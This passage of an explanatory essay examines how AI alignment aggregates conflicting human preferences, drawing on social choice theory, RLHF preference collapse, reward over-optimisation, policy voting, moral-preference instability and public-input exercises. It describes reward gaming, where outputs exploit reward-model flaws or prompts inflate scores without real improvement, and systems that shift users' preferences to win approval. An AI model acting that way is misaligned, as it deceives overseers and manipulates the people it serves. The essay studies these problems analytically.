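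In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not prevent it. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied responses (the entropy of the policy), which makes the ideal policy proportional to e^r. Slocum and colleagues keep a separate term that holds the policy close to the reference policy, so developers can adjust variety and closeness independently.

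A policy proportional to e^r reproduces the population's split when there are two responses, but with three it reproduces the split implied by the reward model, which can be quite different. In the chatbot example, the policy would give B 58% of the time, A 29% and C 13%, although 51 people rank A first and nobody ranks C first. More variety isn't always better. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between standard training and full proportionality, and suggest that favouring the majority can help when some of the disagreement is random error.

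The formula describes an ideal optimum, which actual training may not reach. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained language models on questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question had two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension. To simulate disagreement, they flipped the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. The table shows how often the model favoured the majority's side on new questions. They trained separate models towards each side and averaged the results, so the figure before training was 50%.

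| Training labels | λ = 5 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
| 75–25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55–45 | 47% | 70% |

Under strong pressure, a 25% minority had no more effect than no minority at all. With 55–45 labels, the reward model scored the majority's side higher on only about two thirds of new questions, so training probably still amplified whichever side scored higher, despite the seemingly milder result. These values of λ aren't comparable with the ones above, because the learned reward gaps were much smaller than a perfect fit would give. For the 75–25 labels, the typical gap was between 0.03 and 0.26, compared with 1.1 for a perfect fit.

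A narrow default would matter less if users could ask for something else. Dierking and colleagues tested whether a model would answer from either side when told to. A Llama model could do this on 88% of questions before fine-tuning, but on only 0.9% after fine-tuning on one side's answers alone. In most failures, the model also could not tell which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone raised the figure to 95%, though without instructions the model still answered from the trained side on 90% of questions.

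The multiple-choice scores may exaggerate the loss. When the same models answered in their own words and had to argue against their training, their average score for following the instruction fell only from 6.28 to 5.12 out of 7, where 4 is neutral.

Developers could also set a target for how often each perspective appears and penalise departures from it. Dierking and colleagues prove that the resulting shares are a weighted geometric mean of the target and the shares that RLHF would produce. If we weight the two equally, a target of 55–45 and an RLHF result of 99.8–0.2 combine to about 96–4, so the penalty has to be strong to preserve much of the minority's share. Someone also has to choose the target, which again raises the question of how to count votes.

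### Searching for options that predicted voters approve

Strong optimisation also magnifies mistakes in the predictions. When the Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings to pick the best of 16 drafts, it favours drafts whose support the predictions overestimate, and choosing from more drafts makes this worse.

Suppose the true support for ordinary drafts averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation. Suppose also that one draft in 100 exploits a flaw in the predictions and has predicted support of 90% but true support of 20%. The table shows the average results when a system picks the draft with the highest predicted support.

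| Drafts searched | Predicted support of the winner | True support of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 52% |
| 16 | 67% | 51% |
| 100 | 82% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 20% |

A little search helps, because ordinary drafts with high predicted support are usually better than average, but a wide search almost always finds a draft that scores well because of the flaw. No voting axiom prevents this. If all the voters' models share the flaw, every predicted ballot ranks the bad draft first, and Pareto optimality then requires the system to do the same. Adding voters doesn't correct shared errors, which are likely when one network predicts everybody's ballot. The Habermas Machine limits the damage by letting people rank the winning drafts themselves.

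*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the stage at which raising the predicted reward lowers the true reward. The classic experiments come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that the true score was always known. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, roughly following

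d · (c₁ − c₂ · ln d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The score peaks at d = e^(c₁/c₂ − 1). In these experiments, the usual penalty did not measurably improve the gold score achieved at a given distance, so its main benefit was to limit how far training went. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

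The decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so more search does no harm. Without the one draft in 100, true support in the table would keep rising, to 61% with 1,000 drafts. Whether the decline occurs depends on whether optimisation favours responses that the model overrates more than others.

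Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a reward model's errors on rare outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a policy produces two outputs 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks reliable on typical samples. But it gives its highest reward to the rare output, which is the least acceptable of the three, and strong optimisation shifts the policy towards that output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 experiment in which changing a prompt raised a score for explanation quality from 23% to 80%. The new explanations copied the expected wording but were no better at identifying defects.

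### Voting over whole policies

A system that takes many actions in a row presents another problem, because people care about the overall course of events. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, propose voting on whole policies. They assume that everyone agrees on how actions change the world but has a different reward function. They use only each person's ranking of the policies, to avoid depending on the scale of anyone's rewards.

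There are too many policies to list. One of Alamdari and colleagues' test problems has 243 situations and six possible actions in each, which gives about 10^189 policies even without counting those that choose actions at random. They instead describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. These descriptions form a geometric shape, and a voter's score for a policy is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies the voter likes less. The Borda winner is the policy with the highest total score across voters.

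They also prove a fairness guarantee. There is always a policy that every voter likes at least as much as 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies, however many voters there are. The policy at the shape's centre of mass achieves this. For example, suppose a system repeatedly chooses among three actions, and each of three voters objects to a different one. Choosing each action a third of the time is then at least as good, for every voter, as 44% of policies, and no other policy does better for the worst-off voter. With more actions and voters, the figure falls towards 37%. (The paper's own example has each voter favour a different action, but the equal split then scores 56%, so objections are needed to show that the bound is tight.)

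Alamdari and colleagues simulated an inspector who could visit one of five warehouses at a time, with five voters who each cared about a different warehouse. The policy that maximised the lowest voter score had a Gini index of 0.02 (0 means equal satisfaction), and the Borda policy's index was only slightly higher. Maximising total reward gave 0.44. However, the voters' rewards had deliberately different scales, and the index used rescaled rewards. Rescaling the rewards before adding them up would probably have removed much of the difference in the index.

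Measuring by volume also brings back the problem of near-copies. Suppose there are two actions and two voters with opposite preferences. The fairest policy by this measure chooses each action half the time. If the designer lists the first action twice under different names, policies that favour it make up more of the volume, and the fairest policy then chooses it 71% of the time.

Finding the winner can also be hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the plurality winner. Standard optimisation software handled the warehouse problem, but a chatbot has vastly more possible situations than the warehouses do.

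### People who discount the future differently

Policies that unfold over time raise another conflict. Pitis (2023) illustrates it with work and play in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. A day of play is worth 0.5, but its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses 10% of its value with each day of delay. An agent that adds the two together values its options as follows.

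| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. The two objectives could also belong to two people who share a household robot.

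Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Harsanyi's theorem, covered in the previous section, requires the collective value to be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If the two people multiply tomorrow's value by γ₁ and γ₂, then today's plan weights their interests tomorrow by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂, but tomorrow the weights will be w₁ and w₂ again. The two sets of weights agree on every choice only if γ₁ = γ₂. Otherwise, a system whose rewards depend only on the current situation and action cannot both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and stick to its plans.

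The solution is to let rewards depend on history. After each day, the system multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. On the first day, play beats work by 0.5 to 0.3. On the second, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so work beats play by 0.27 to 0.25, and the system keeps to its plan. It has to store only one extra number per person.

This makes the system consistent but means that the first day's preferences continue to determine its behaviour. After ten days, the weight on play is only 0.3% of the weight on work. If people change their minds, a consistent system keeps following what they used to want. Pitis suggests gradually blending in current preferences. In one simulation, people came to value occasional play, and the blended system adopted their new preference after 24 steps. Its plan was still worth 3.16 out of a possible 3.20 when measured by the original preferences.

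### Majorities that contradict each other

A developer might instead hold votes on general principles and train the system to follow the results. Conitzer and colleagues warn that combining judgments can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. The standard example is the *discursive dilemma*.

Suppose 100 people are deciding whether a chatbot should answer questions about doses of illegal drugs. They all agree that it should if and only if the information reduces harm and misuse is rare.

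| | Reduces harm? | Misuse is rare? | Should it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 people | Yes | No | No |
| 33 people | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (67) | Yes (67) | No (66) |

Each person's judgments are consistent, but the majority's three judgments contradict the rule that everyone accepts. A chatbot trained on all three results would agree that the information reduces harm and that misuse is rare, but still refuse to answer. Unlike a majority cycle, this contradiction can arise from yes-or-no questions alone.

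If the developer holds votes only on the two reasons, the chatbot answers although 66 people object. If the developer holds a vote only on the conclusion, the chatbot refuses, although no majority supports either possible reason for refusing. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem has no general solution if a method must accept any consistent set of individual judgments, treat people equally, and settle every question in the same way using only the answers to that question. Voting on complete, consistent sets of answers avoids contradictions, but 20 independent yes-or-no questions produce about a million sets to rank.

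### New prompts and new people

An axiom applies only to the alternatives and voters in the profile. When a user asks something new, there are no ballots, so the outcome depends on how the model generalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the trained policy's responses the *reward-model generalisation gap*. For example, a reward model may learn that people prefer longer answers, but this pattern can fail once the policy writes answers longer than any in the data.

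Generalisation can also extend a majority's view to questions nobody voted on. When Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned models on one side's answers, they left out every question about work and family. The final Llama models still chose that side on 99% of the questions in both areas. A group that wins a vote about travel plans could therefore change the advice others get about their children.

As noted earlier, models tend to predict the answers of minorities less well, which makes it harder to extend predictions to new people in those groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the same user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 70% of people hold the majority view on each of these, and the three are independent, a policy that always follows the majority would fully match about 34% of users.

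### Systems that change the preferences they follow

The discussion so far has assumed that people's preferences are independent of the system. But a chatbot that talks to millions of people may change what they want, and then learn from the changed preferences. Suppose the 51–49 vote leads a chatbot to give the partisan answer, and this persuades five of the 49. The next vote is 56–44. Majority rule worked correctly both times, but the first result partly caused the second.

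Training for long-term approval can reward this kind of influence. Suppose one policy has 60% approval every month for a year. Another has 50% in the first month but changes people's views, so that 80% approve in each of the next 11. Adding up the monthly approval rates gives 9.3 for the second policy and 7.2 for the first. If we judged the second policy by people's original views, its total would be only 6.

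Personalising a system doesn't remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation may reinforce each user's existing views and narrow the information they see.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each one either risks undesirable influence on those preferences or makes the system too cautious. Even unanimous preferences can be ambiguous in this setting. If everyone now prefers policy X to policy Y, but living with Y would make everyone prefer Y, Pareto optimality favours X under their current preferences and Y under the preferences they would develop. People sometimes welcome such a change, as when they learn to enjoy a subject they once found dull, so a rule that always favours the original preferences would sometimes be wrong too.

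## Whose preferences count and what a vote can justify

Every voting rule starts from a list of voters and a list of alternatives, and somebody has to draw up those lists. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides a designer's decisions into three. *Standing* concerns who or what has a say, *measurement* concerns how to find out their views, including which questions to ask, and *aggregation* concerns how to combine those views. The axioms in earlier sections cover only aggregation.

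### Choices that come before the vote

Baum uses the speed of self-driving cars as one example. Driving fast saves the occupants time, while driving economically is better for almost everybody else. Suppose 30 of a town's 100 residents own such cars, and the manufacturer follows the majority.

| Who has standing | How the manufacturer measures views | Fast | Economical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Driving records | 24 | 6 |
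| Owners | Questionnaire | 12 | 18 |
| All residents | Driving records for owners, questionnaire for the rest | 34 | 66 |

Simple majority has all the properties in May's theorem, but the winner still depends on who votes and how their preferences are measured. Twelve of the owners drive fast but say that cars should drive economically. Baum describes a similar driver, an environmentalist who speeds, and thinks there is a case for taking either the person's behavior or their stated preference as their true view.

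A vote can't settle these questions by itself, because somebody must first decide who can vote. Baum points out that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The same problem arises for children, future generations, animals and AI systems. AI systems could outnumber human voters because they are easy to copy. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum adds that people could try to change the result by changing the population, for instance through fertility policy or even genocide.

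How preferences are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated discount rates ran from −6%, which means the future matters more than the present, to infinity, which means it doesn't matter at all. Some of this range reflects what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to differences in the studies' methods.

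### Whom the Moral Machine asked, and about what

The voters in the Moral Machine system were people who chose to visit the website. Suppose 45% of a population favours swerving in some dilemma, and people with this view are one and a half times as likely as others to visit. They would then make up about 55% of visitors. With a million visitors, the estimate would be very precise but still about ten percentage points too high, and a voting rule that treats all visitors equally would not correct it.

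The website's design also determined the features visitors compared. Its characters included men and women, doctors, executives, criminals and homeless people, so visitors had to choose between victims who differed in gender or profession. They could not answer that gender should make no difference. Suppose 90% of people think it should make no difference and pick at random when two victims differ only in gender, while the other 10% always save the woman. She wins by 55% to 45%, so plurality, Borda and Copeland would all save her. A developer can prevent this by removing gender from the features, but the developer makes that decision before anyone votes.

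*Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* argues more broadly that the website's questions are the wrong ones, and that the choices are framed so that respondents are bound to make bad decisions.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

A person's vote is a poor guide for an AI system if the same person would vote the other way a few days later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's choices stay the same when they are asked repeatedly which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

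The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. On three easy questions, participants gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time. On three questions that divided the group, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six questions.

These percentages can make people seem more consistent than they are. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score 59% on average. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time.

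People do not seem to have changed their answers mainly out of carelessness. On the divisive questions, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They also wavered more when a model of their preferences gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues note that this is awkward for preference learning, because close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs one feature against another.

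They also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible questions, while models of an artificial respondent that followed a fixed rule agreed on about 89%, so fitting error could explain roughly half of the disagreement. Models of different people agreed on 73%, only slightly less than models of the same person. The true gap is probably larger, because the models compared across people used all of each person's sessions and so probably contained less fitting error.

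Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. They also compared models of each person across sessions. Individually trained models made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. For the less stable group, the errors also tended to grow with time since training.

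Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from working out what matters, but that choices alone often can't show which has happened.

Similar instability appears in other tasks. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. When the same people answered again about a week later, between 8% and 20% had moved to the opposite side of the scale, depending on the dilemma.

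In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

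On one of the divisive kidney questions, 53% of all answers favoured the same patient, and Boerstler and colleagues doubt that we can be certain of such a lead when people waver this much. Wavering doesn't necessarily reverse a majority, but it can if one side loses more votes than the other, as with the prediction errors described earlier. Suppose 54 of 100 people usually favour patient A over patient B. If everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, A still gets about 53 votes on average, but if A's supporters waver 20% of the time and B's only 5%, A gets fewer than 46.

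People on one side of a question may answer less consistently than people on the other. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher than the less consistent half. The scale may explain part of this gap, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who removes inconsistent voters to improve measurement also changes whose preferences count, and here people who see less harm would lose influence.

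### The case for aggregating preferences

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide alignment. We can set out their reasoning in five premises.

1. AI systems affect many people, and developers should ideally consider the preferences of all of them.
2. Those people will give conflicting input.
3. Developers have to turn the input into consistent behaviour, so they aggregate it whether or not they call it that.
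4. Aggregating on principle is likely to make the system fairer, provide more accurate feedback on questions of fact, and win broader acceptance.
5. Social choice theory offers methods for doing this and has studied how they go wrong.

They conclude that developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it.

The third premise is weaker if different groups can have different systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up between restaurants instead of making a minority eat somewhere it hates. But they warn that systems with different goals might conflict, and that a national government may need one system for everybody.

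The benefits in the fourth premise can also conflict. According to Baum, the claim that crowds produce better results needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. People who defend voting as a fair procedure usually want to avoid imposing any such standard. Baum also rejects a third motive, that designers could avoid ethical choices by leaving them to society, because designers would still have to decide who has standing, how to measure their views and how to aggregate them.

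The conclusion concerns only how to combine people's input. Many of the objections apply mainly to a stronger claim, that whatever most people prefer is right.

### Preferences, reasons and claims

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that current methods confuse annotators' judgments about which response is more helpful with judgments about what the system should do all things considered. For example, someone may find detailed instructions for picking a lock more helpful than a refusal, and still prefer that a chatbot for children refuse. The paper also argues that adding up preferences ignores how contested people's values are. It recommends that people agree on norms for each kind of AI system, instead of aligning one powerful system with the preferences of humanity as a whole.

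This would probably improve the questions that developers ask. They would still need a decision procedure, because people disagree about norms too, and voting on several norms separately can produce the contradictions described in the previous section. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Respondents would justify each ranking by saying how well the responses satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system would then learn to rate responses on each principle, and learn separately how to combine the ratings. This would let people's reasons influence the result, but someone would still have to choose the principles on the list.

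In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) raise a different objection. They argue that neither the idea that AI should follow human intentions nor the idea that it should be helpful, honest and harmless takes seriously the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. In a talk on the same argument at the University of Oxford, Gabriel proposed that AI systems should instead follow principles that emerge from fair processes.

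The paper's subtitle describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims", and claims differ from preferences. Suppose 99 people want a chatbot to reveal a neighbour's illness because they are curious, and the neighbour objects. The 99 would win a vote, but they have no claim to the information, while the neighbour has a strong claim to keep it private. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength to argue for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If two patients have claims to one kidney and the first claim is twice as strong, one way to respect both claims in proportion would be a lottery that gives the first patient twice the second's chance, regardless of how many other people support each patient.

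But people also disagree about who has a claim and how strong it is. A fair process for settling these disagreements could well include voting, so this account seems to limit what people should vote on more than it rules out voting.

### Popular approval and moral truth

The philosopher Hubert Etienne criticises the use of the Moral Machine more directly. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the critique, the experiment was meant to describe what people believe, but it inspired automated decision-making that amounts to a public vote. Etienne argues that its methods were not sound enough to support this use. Etienne calls the approach "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation" in the abstract of a talk, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, and sees theories of computational social choice as a danger to democracies.

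A defender can reply that somebody has to program the car, and that the engineers' own opinions have no better claim to be right. Noothigattu and colleagues also limited their system to cases that the law had not settled. A defender can also treat votes as estimates of the right answer, but Condorcet's jury theorem supports this reply only if people are right more often than not. If three voters are each independently right one time in three, their majority is right only 26% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure.

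Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, extend the criticism to RLHF and constitutional AI. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, neither these methods nor crowdsourcing gives enough reason to believe an AI system's answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it. Better voting rules might help with legitimacy, but a rule that satisfied every desirable axiom wouldn't show that the winning answer is correct.

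### Rights and laws as limits on the vote

Most democracies don't let majorities decide everything. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that norms of justice apply to some uses of AI, and that systems in these settings must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A car that spares executives before homeless people would be hard to defend by these standards, however many people voted for it. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly issued guidelines against choosing between potential victims by personal features such as age or gender.

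A developer can apply such limits before or after the vote, and the order can change the result. In the chatbot example, the balanced answer B wins the Borda count, although 51 of the 100 people prefer the partisan answer A. Suppose a law bans refusals, which rules out C. If the developer holds the vote first and then checks whether the winner is legal, B still wins. If the developer removes C first, A beats B by 51 points to 49, so removing a losing option changes the winner.

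Sen's paradox showed that individual rights can also conflict with unanimity, so a developer who protects them has to accept that some axioms will fail. People disagree about which rights exist. Laws come from institutions with established procedures for settling such disagreements, but a developer whose system operates in many countries has to reconcile many sets of laws.

### What developers do with public input

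In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. Conitzer and colleagues cite it as a more principled approach than the one used for the original constitution, which Anthropic's researchers had put together "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

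The voting platform, Polis, sorted participants into opinion groups by how they voted. Anthropic then favoured statements with high *group-aware consensus*, a score calculated by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group has 80 members and the other has 20. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group scores 0.45. A statement supported by 70% of each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although 82 people support the first and only 70 support the second. The method gives a small group far more influence than a headcount would, but the result depends on how the software draws the groups.

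Anthropic edited the chosen statements into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. The company also decided what to carry over into its products. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar effort to compare public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part. Roughly a third were from the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the responses.

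A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. As OpenAI acknowledges, this probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

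OpenAI did not use a voting rule to turn the rankings into the final text. Either a researcher or a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, then proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers were less willing to change rules with higher authority in the Model Spec. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

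The axioms therefore offer no guarantees about the result. The reviewers could have rejected a change even if all 1,000 participants had wanted it. OpenAI argues that people who judge one prompt at a time cannot see some of the risks, such as the risk that a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a mass scale. That is a reasonable argument for a review, but not for the company alone carrying it out. OpenAI has elsewhere described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but in this exercise it used the public's views as evidence and made the decision itself.
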